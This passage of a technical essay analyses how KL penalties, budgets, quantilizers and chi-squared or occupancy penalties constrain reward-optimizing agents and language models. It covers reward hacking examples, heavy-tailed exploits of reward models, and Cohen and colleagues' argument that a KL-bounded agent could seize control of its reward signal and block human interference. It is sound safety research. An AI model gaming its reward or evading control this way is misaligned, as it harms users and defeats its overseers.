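The limit is this weak because KL divergence averages over the agent's own behaviour. Making the event 500 million times more likely adds about 20 nats when the event happens and almost nothing when it doesn't, which averages to 10. To keep the event below one in a million, the budget would have to be about 0.000006 nats. Small divergences per token also add up, since 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens is already 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

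The agent reaches these probabilities only if using its KL budget on E gains it enough reward. Under the Boltzmann formula, an event does not become more likely than it was under the reference policy if none of its outcomes scores above the reference's average reward, so the dangerous catastrophes are the ones that happen to score well.

### Penalties and budgets fail in different ways

A penalty and a budget both lead to Boltzmann policies when the budget limits the agent. The designer fixes the temperature when using a penalty, and the divergence then depends on the rewards, whereas a budget fixes the maximum divergence, and the agent in effect lowers its temperature until it reaches that maximum.

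Suppose the one-in-a-billion event earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With a penalty at τ = 0.1, the event's probability rises to 0.0022%, at a divergence of only 0.0002 nats. An agent that can instead use up to 10 nats of divergence raises the event's probability to 52%, which corresponds to an effective temperature of about 0.048. The penalty at τ = 0.1 also guarantees a divergence of at most 10 nats for any rewards between 0 and 1, because the agent never accepts a penalty larger than the reward it can gain. Knowing the divergence alone is therefore much less informative than knowing the temperature and the range of the rewards.

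The comparison reverses if the agent finds a flaw that earns 5 instead of 1. The event then becomes almost certain under the penalty, but its probability under the budget stays at 52%. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned a language model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so stopped the agent from learning. So they switched to a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

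A hard KL budget can also bring back the jump that regularization was supposed to remove. Suppose there are two actions, a uniform reference and a budget of 0.1 nats. The agent shifts as far as the budget allows toward whichever action looks better, however small the lead, and takes it 72% of the time. If a tiny error reverses the lead, that action's probability drops from 72% to 28%.

### Quantilizers cap every event

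Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them. With q = 0.01, it takes a random action from the top 1% of what the reference might do.

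A quantilizer keeps the top q fraction of the reference policy's probability, ranked by estimated value, and multiplies the probabilities it keeps by 1/q. No event can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. Value errors can change which actions are kept, but not this limit. With q = 0.01, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference has at most a one-in-ten-million chance under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, but a policy constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats of the reference could give the same event a probability of about 25%.

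The cap also keeps a quantilizer's expected harm to at most 1/q times the reference policy's, for any harm function that is never negative. No other policy with this guarantee has a higher estimated value. All the harm could come from a single action, so the guarantee requires capping the probability of each action a at π_ref(a)/q. The quantilizer has the highest estimated value under those caps because it assigns the maximum allowed probability to the highest-valued actions first.

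This protection can reduce the estimated reward only slightly. If estimated rewards are normally distributed under the reference, the best policy within a KL divergence of 10 nats raises the average by about 4.5 standard deviations, and a quantilizer with the same divergence raises it by about 4.1. But the best policy gets 16% of its outcomes from a region more than 5.47 standard deviations above the reference mean, which the reference reaches about once in 45 million attempts. The quantilizer reaches that region at most 0.05% of the time.

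*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what it must mean for a reference policy to be "safe" if quantilization is to work. Carey splits true performance into the reward the agent receives and an implicit part that the designer left out. If the implicit part can only lower performance, and lowers the reference's by at most k on average, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average reward minus k/q. For some q, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

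If the implicit part can also be positive without limit, imitating the reference is the only policy with a guarantee. The reference's occasional harms and benefits might cancel on average, but a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. The reference's expected harm therefore has to be low without counting its benefits.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards: driving a car out of a valley, controlling a one-legged robot, and playing video pinball. He approximated the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. Agents trained only to maximize the misleading reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two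 tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

Repeated decisions weaken the cap just as they weaken the ratio bound. An agent that quantilizes each of 100 decisions separately with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as under the reference. A designer can instead cap how often the agent visits each state over the whole task, relative to the reference. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so a linear program can find the best policy if the task is small enough. This cap limits any harm that adds up from state to state, but not harm that depends on a pattern of actions. An agent that makes 1,000 choices between buying and selling can encode any 1,000-bit message, even if no single choice is more than twice as likely as under the reference.

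### Continuity and bounded departure are separate protections

Quantilizers can jump when values are nearly tied. Return to the safe action worth 1.00 and the unsafe one worth 0.99, with a reference that takes the unsafe action 1% of the time. The table shows how often each kind of agent takes the unsafe action with correct values, with the two errors of 0.01 that swap the estimates, and with a large error that raises the unsafe action's estimate by 1:

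| Policy | Correct values | Errors of 0.01 | Error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, τ = 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.10% | 99.5% |
| KL budget of 0.69 nats | 0% | 28% | 28% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Boltzmann, τ = 0.1, values clipped to 0.95–1.02 | 0.91% | 1.10% | 1.2% |

Small errors barely affect the Boltzmann policy, but a large enough error can concentrate it almost entirely on any action to which the reference gives positive probability. The quantilizer jumps from 0% to 2%, but goes no higher however large the error is. Continuity limits the difference between two versions of an agent, but if value errors may be large, it also matters how far the agent can depart from a policy the developer already trusts, and the quantilizer bounds that departure.

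Clipping the value estimates to an interval of width τ ln(1/q) ensures that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Clipping never increases the difference between two sets of estimates, so the continuity bounds still hold. However, the agent can't distinguish between actions whose values lie beyond the same end of the interval, and actions that are rare under the reference must stay rare even if they are good.

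### An adversary who changes the rewards

Another argument for regularization treats it as preparation for the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a version for entropy bonuses. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend it to KL penalties with any reference. For a single decision, the regularized objective equals the policy's expected reward after an adversary has changed the rewards as harmfully as the rules allow:

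J(π) = min over allowed Δ of Σ π(a) ( r(a) − Δ(a) )

The adversary lowers the reward of action a by Δ(a), or raises it if Δ(a) is negative, and may choose any changes that satisfy

Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The regularized optimum is therefore the policy with the best guaranteed reward against this adversary. The adversary's most harmful choice is Δ(a) = τ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference and raises the reward of the others. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time, and the adversary changes both rewards to 1.62, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy.

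The rules require the average of Δ under the reference to be zero or less, so the adversary can't lower one reward without raising another. The value errors discussed so far don't have to satisfy this constraint, because they can be up to ε in any combination. An adversary that could choose any such errors would lower every reward by ε, and the greedy policy would still have the best guaranteed reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that smoothing is the best way to protect reward against these errors.

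It does give useful protection against large errors in actions that the reference rarely takes. Suppose the true reward is r − Δ for an arbitrary Δ. Subtracting a suitable constant from Δ makes it satisfy the rules, which gives

true expected reward of π ≥ J(π) − τ ln( Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) )

If the agent overestimates by 1 the value of an action that the reference takes with probability one in a billion, then at τ = 0.1 the guarantee falls by only 0.000002. Once the overestimate passes about τ ln(10⁹), or 2.1, the guarantee falls almost one for one, so an overestimate of 100 lowers it by 98. With a quantilizer at q = 0.01, the guarantee would fall by at most 0.00001 for the same error, because it depends on the reference's average error rather than an exponential average. KL penalties protect against very large errors only if those errors are extremely rare under the reference, and heavy-tailed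 errors are not rare enough.

Brekelmans and colleagues also found that the entropy version of the theorem can be misleading. With finitely many actions, its adversary never lowers any reward. In the example, both rewards rise to 2.31 because the objective counts the entropy bonus as reward. The equivalent KL penalty toward the uniform reference subtracts the constant τ ln|A|, so its guarantee covers some reward decreases.

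Eysenbach and Levine tested entropy-regularized agents on four simulated control tasks, using the worst rewards that their theorem permits. These agents kept a high worst-case reward, while agents trained by standard reinforcement learning did not. The test confirms the theorem, but it isn't evidence that real reward errors stay within the theorem's limits. In a separate test, they trained a robot to insert a peg into a hole, then moved the hole by up to 2 centimetres. At the worst positions 1.5 or 2 centimetres away, only the entropy-regularized agent still succeeded, apparently because it had learned many different routes. A KL penalty toward a reference that always takes the same route could remove this advantage, even if that route is safe.

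## Are value errors small enough for these guarantees?

The stability bounds for Boltzmann policies depend on ε, the largest value error over all states and actions. For a language model, the values usually come from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an output. Developers can measure its average error on test data, but they can't check every possible output, so they don't know ε. Critics of smoothing doubt that ε is small. Defenders can reply that large errors matter little if the language model seldom produces the outputs where they occur, and a KL penalty is supposed to keep those outputs rare.

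### Optimization leads to the least reliable values

A reward model learns from the outputs of a reference policy, so it has little evidence about outputs that this policy almost never produces. Hand-written rewards have a similar weakness. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which an agent controls a few cars and is rewarded for the average speed of all cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximized average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The paper finds that in many realistic cases the proxy reward differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

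Training on human preferences doesn't limit the size of the errors either. The standard method assumes that people prefer output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are their rewards. Reward gaps of 10 and 20 in A's favor both imply that people choose A more than 99.99% of the time, so comparisons barely distinguish them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward errors can therefore grow without limit even when the training loss is as low as possible.

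An optimizer then looks for the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in N by √N·ε_rms and is right about all the others. Its root mean square error is then only ε_rms, but a batch of N outputs contains an overrated one about 63% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound in which the loss grows in proportion to √N·ε_rms until it reaches a fixed limit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-valued outputs have by far the largest effect on the quality a model gains for a given KL divergence.

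### A KL limit weights errors by the reference policy

Let f(a) be the amount by which the estimate for output a exceeds its true value. To bound the average of f under a policy π, choose any positive number λ and define a distribution ν that favours overrated outputs:

ν(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(λ·f(a)) / E_ref[ exp(λ·f) ]

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π‖ν) = KL(π‖π_ref) − λ·E_π[f] + ln E_ref[ exp(λ·f) ]

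The left side is never negative, so

E_π[f] ≤ ( KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[ exp(λ·f) ] ) / λ

This is the change-of-measure inequality. It holds for every policy and every positive λ, so a designer can use whichever λ gives the lowest bound. Setting λ = 1/τ recovers the guarantee against an adversary who changes the rewards. The largest error no longer appears in the bound, and errors enter only through an average over the reference policy's outputs, though the exponential gives large overestimates much more weight.

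Suppose the errors under the reference are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The logarithm is then λ²s²/2, and the best choice of λ gives E_π[f] ≤ s·√(2·KL). With s = 0.1, the policy's outputs are overrated on average by at most 0.14 at a KL of 1 nat and 0.45 at 10 nats. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so a bound based on ε would guarantee nothing here. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the total gain in reward grows at most in proportion to √KL if the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It also shows how much of that gain carries over to the true reward after subtracting a term for overestimation.

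The inequality limits lost reward, but the same average errors also control how far the policy moves. Let π be the Boltzmann policy for the true values and π̂ the one for the estimates. Adding the KL divergences in both directions cancels the normalizing constants:

KL(π̂‖π) + KL(π‖π̂) = ( E_π̂[f] − E_π[f] ) / τ

By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least four times the squared total variation distance. If s = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and both policies stay within 1 nat of the reference, the distance is at most 0.27. If the error were uniformly at most 0.01, the distance would be at most 0.05, so the weaker assumption about errors gives a weaker guarantee.

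At low temperatures the guarantee can become useless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the change in true reward by the root mean square difference between two reward functions under the reference policy, multiplied by the true reward's standard deviation and a constant. In the worst case, the constant is exp(2B/τ)/τ, where B is the largest reward and τ is the temperature. With B = 1, it is 7.4 at τ = 1 but about 4.9 billion at τ = 0.1.

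### Heavy-tailed errors can defeat any KL limit

If the average of exp(λ·f) is infinite for every positive λ, the change-of-measure inequality gives no finite bound. This happens when the overestimates are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate above x falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−λx).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how a policy can exploit such errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy earns an arbitrarily large average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction has three steps:

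1. Choose a high threshold t, and let p be the small probability that the reference produces an output with a proxy reward above t.
2. Raise the total probability of those outputs to c/t, for some constant c, without changing their relative probabilities.
3. Each of them earns more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p).

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The divergence doesn't vanish with an exponential tail, because ln(1/p) then grows in proportion to t. The argument applies to language models because each token is just added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

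For a numerical example, let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Let X be independent of V and exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. The table uses c = 10. Its last column shows the best true gain for the same KL divergence when X is instead normal with standard deviation 1:

| Threshold t | New probability of outputs above t | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with normal errors |
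|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.00003 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15.0 | 0.0000003 | 0.14 |

Nearly every output above the threshold t is there because of its error, so selecting these outputs barely raises V. The proxy gain can also grow without limit. In an example with a Student t-distribution, Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of outputs above the threshold to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. As t grows, the average reward goes to infinity while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

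Normally distributed errors are much less harmful because exp((V + X)/τ) is the product of exp(V/τ) and exp(X/τ). If V and X are independent, the Boltzmann policy shifts V exactly as it would with a perfect reward at the same temperature. Part of the KL divergence comes from favoring high X, but this doesn't reduce V. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero.

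The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both go to infinity, and true utility might rise as well. They are more pessimistic about a hard KL cap, because once the average proxy reward is large, an agent gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme. It can make room for this under the cap by giving up quality everywhere else.

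### Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true utility V is again normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V and has a light tail. But as the threshold on the proxy rises, the average true utility of the outputs above it goes to zero, because a very high score usually belongs to a mediocre output with a large error.

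*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reports signs of a similar pattern in real reward models. The study used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases. But for most of the reward models tested, the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance, so the highest scores could belong to incorrect answers. In some settings, accuracy fell as N increased.

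The same calculation applies to a KL penalty. Suppose the reference is right half the time, correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If both sets of scores are normal, regularization multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp( 1/τ − 0.345/τ² )

The difference in means has more effect at high temperatures, and the difference in variances has more effect at low ones. As the temperature falls, accuracy rises to 67% at τ = 0.7, returns to about 50% at τ = 0.35, and drops to 2.6% at τ = 0.2. A designer who looked only at the tail of the overall scores would find nothing unusual.

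### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution but were still compatible with a light tail.

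Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also used an adversarial search method to find token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × ( ln 0.01 + 1339.70 ) ≈ 13.35 nats

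It would gain only about 0.02 in reward. A policy with the same divergence could gain far more by always choosing from the best 1/630,000 of Llama's outputs. The search therefore did not find the kind of exploit described in the theorem.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. The models are small and old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests measured rewards rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy tails in V and X would otherwise have to cancel. But they acknowledge that errors and utility are probably not independent, which may explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall under heavy optimization.

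A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether the tail looks heavy over the range of rewards an agent can reach. In the numerical example, the failure at 0.15 nats requires proxy rewards above 1,000, so clipping the reward at 10 would prevent it. But in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent, clipping would also give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward.

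More recent tests suggest that ordinary samples can miss dangerous errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to attack a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, directly with token sequences that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than a normal distribution's. The score from a separate reward model not used in training rose and then fell. This doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns tails under the reference policy, not under a trained one.

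### Chi-squared penalties need only a finite variance

One proposed repair replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, the average squared change in relative probability:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[ ( π/π_ref − 1 )² ]

The difference between the average error under π and under the reference is E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)·f]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[f] − E_ref[f] ≤ s · √χ²

where s is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. This bound holds for any error with a finite variance, including the heavy-tailed error in the numerical example. As the threshold there rises from 100 to 10,000, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to about a million. The bound is also close to the best possible. Best-of-N sampling makes no output more than N times as likely, so its chi-squared divergence is at most N − 1, and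 the resulting limit of about √N·s matches the lower bound for best-of-N up to a constant.

A chi-squared penalty also restores the continuity guarantee without assuming a small error everywhere. Suppose the penalty is (τ/2)·χ². Completing the square shows that the best ratio π/π_ref is the valid ratio closest to 1 + Q/τ, with squared distances averaged over the reference. Moving two points to their closest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so

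total variation distance ≤ ε_rms / (2τ)

where ε_rms is the root mean square error under the reference. This has the same form as the Lipschitz bound ε/(2τ) for Boltzmann policies, with an average error in place of the largest one.

Chi-squared regularization can limit the effect of an overestimated value far more than KL regularization does. Suppose all actions are equally good, but the agent overestimates by 3 the value of an action that the reference policy takes with probability one in a billion. At τ = 0.1, a KL-regularized agent takes that action 99.99% of the time, while a chi-squared-regularized agent takes it about three times in 100 million. As with clipping, the chi-squared-regularized agent would take the action just as rarely if it really were that much better. A chi-squared penalty can also give low-valued actions zero probability, so the ratio bound for rare catastrophes no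 longer holds.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) combines the KL and chi-squared penalties, which keeps every action possible. If rewards range from 0 to R, the combination lets any action's probability grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/τ, whereas KL alone allows exp(R/τ). The paper's algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. With n comparisons, the learned policy's shortfall relative to any other policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

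The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the regularized optimum and that preferences follow the standard formula. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The guarantee covers only errors that come from limited data. If annotators consistently prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, the algorithm will learn that preference, and collecting more comparisons won't correct it.

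Zhang and colleagues tested a related family of penalties, Rényi divergences, whose order-2 member is ln(1 + χ²). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward that they made heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, the evaluation reward rose and then collapsed, but with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because all runs used the same penalty coefficient and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

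### Penalizing visited states instead of actions

Small changes in an agent's actions can gradually lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted.

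Their theorem assumes that proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the reference visits. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. Suppose χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.8. With r = 0.9, the true reward must improve by at least 0.40 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the bound is negative and an improvement isn't guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

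They tested the penalties in five environments, with five random seeds each. The table shows median true rewards for four of them, with the traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
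| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |

Including visited states in the penalty made a large difference for glucose control, where penalties on actions alone did no better than the reference policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared had a smaller effect. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. When a language model writes a single response, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so including visited states should matter mainly for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

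These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. The theorem recommends a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), but r also depends on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. The occupancy penalty is harder to compute than a penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network, which may be inaccurate in states that the reference policy seldom visits. Kwa and colleagues add that an occupancy penalty doesn't fix KL divergence's weakness against heavy-tailed errors, so an agent that faces such errors over many steps would need both an occupancy penalty and a divergence other than KL.

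## Does the anchor help when the reference policy is flawed?

The case for anchoring assumed that the reference policy is already safe. In practice, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it can be flawed. It may omit good actions, give some probability to actions those people would never take, copy their biases, be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, or have learned unsafe aims. Depending on the flaw and the reward, a KL penalty can limit the resulting harm, preserve it or amplify it.

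### Reference errors act like value errors

Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

log π(a) = log π_ref(a) + Q(a)/τ − log Z

An error of η in log π_ref(a) therefore has the same effect as an error of τη in Q(a). If the value estimates are wrong by at most ε and the reference's log-probabilities by at most η, together they act like a value error of at most ε + τη. The policy's log-probability for any action then changes by at most 2ε/τ + 2η. Raising the temperature τ shrinks the first term, which comes from value errors, but not the second, which comes from errors in the reference.

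The earlier bound on the loss, ε²/(2τ), becomes

(ε + τη)² / (2τ) = ε²/(2τ) + εη + τη²/2

This is a loss in the regularized objective that uses the correct reference. Raising τ reduces the term in ε² and increases the term in η². The sum is smallest at τ = ε/η, where it equals 2εη. With ε = 0.01 and reference probabilities that are right to within about 10%, the best temperature is about 0.1. If they are right only to within a factor of 2.7, it is 0.01. (The objective itself changes with τ, so this is only a rough guide.)

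For example, suppose a person takes an inferior action 1% of the time, an imitator takes it 10% of the time, and the value estimates are correct in rating it 0.1 lower than the alternative. The regularized agent takes it 3.9% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 9.1% of the time at τ = 1. If a designer raised the temperature to 1 to guard against value errors, the agent would take the inferior action almost as often as the imitator does.

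Whether a flaw grows or shrinks also depends on how the reward treats it. The table shows how often an agent takes the action in question when it has one alternative:

| Flaw in the reference | Reference | KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action nearly missing, worth 0.5 more | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 100% |
| Harmful action not ruled out, overrated by the reward so that it looks better by 1 | 0.0001% | 2.2% | 100% |
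| Harmful habit that costs 0.5 in reward | 10% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Harmful habit that the reward doesn't register | 10% | 10% | anything, because the actions tie |

With the penalty, the agent takes an overrated harmful action far less often than it does with unregularized training, but still 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does. When the reference policy almost never takes a good action, the penalty itself causes the harm.

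### Harmful actions that an imitator fails to rule out

Suppose a trusted person would never take an action, but an imitator takes it with probability one in a million. Suppose also that the action's estimated value is higher than the alternative's by 1. With the imitator as the reference policy and τ = 0.05, the regularized agent's odds of taking the action are the imitator's odds multiplied by exp(20), or about 485 million. The agent then takes it about 99.8% of the time. If the reference were the person's own policy, the agent would never take the action.

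A more accurate imitator helps, but the accuracy has to be extreme at low temperatures:

| Imitator's probability | Agent's probability, τ = 0.1 | Agent's probability, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.05% |

Imitation training does little to make a model that accurate. It usually minimizes KL(person‖imitator), which averages over the person's actions. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to an action the person never takes, this divergence increases by only 0.000001 nats. Data alone also rule the action out slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives an action a probability of about 1/n after n observations without it. An imitator using this rule would need about 500 trillion observations to keep the agent's probability of taking the action below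 one in a million at τ = 0.05. A neural network can do better by generalizing from related situations, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

Removing the bad action afterwards has a drawback too. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference gives bad outputs some probability, so does the regularized optimum, and any policy that produces them less often has a lower regularized return. According to the earlier formula, removing outputs with total probability p under the optimum and rescaling the rest lowers the regularized return by τ ln(1/(1−p)). At τ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the loss is only 0.001, so a developer who can recognize the bad outputs should usually remove them. In the example with p = 99.8%, the loss is 0.31, because the agent gets nearly all its apparent reward from the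 bad action.

### Staying close to an imitator is not staying close to the person

Cohen and colleagues begin their analysis by noting that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that if an agent is near an imitator and the imitator is near a person, the agent can't be far from the person. Suppose again that the imitator takes the forbidden action one time in a million, and that the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is 0.000001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

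Their main theorem shows that the gap can be dangerous even with an ideal imitator, one that predicts the person's behaviour by Solomonoff induction. This method, which no computer can run exactly, formalizes a preference for simple explanations. It gives every computable model of the person's behaviour a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the model's program in bits, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

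Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time the agent is in a position to send a particular kind of email. By the theorem, once E occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life stays below a fixed limit. This limit is the same however careful the imitated person was. It depends on the lengths of three programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognizes E, and one that computes a number specifying how much reward the policy must earn. It also includes a constant for the code of a search procedure.

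The proof constructs a twin for every model of the person:

1. The twin behaves exactly like the original model until E happens, and then switches to seeking reward. Its program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
2. Before E happens, the original and the twin make identical predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
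3. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on models in which the person now starts to seek reward.
4. The imitator gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence between them is therefore at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, but an agent that maximizes reward within a KL budget of this size must get at least as much reward as that policy. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is available only through harmful strategies, such as taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. If they are right and the agent is capable enough to find these strategies, the budget doesn't keep it from using them.

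More training data barely helps. As data is added, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred can become more complex, so recognizing it takes a longer program. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

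How much the theorem matters in practice depends on Δ. A KL limit of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, and code for a search procedure would probably take far more, so the theorem doesn't show that a limit this small would fail. But Δ adds to the KL divergence only once. If Δ is 1,000 bits, it adds about 690 nats, and a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows that much after 69,000 tokens. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, it reduces the total reward by about 69, which an agent that can gain up to 1 at every step could soon make up.

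### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The agent wrote the teacher's side of the conversation. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation ran for 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

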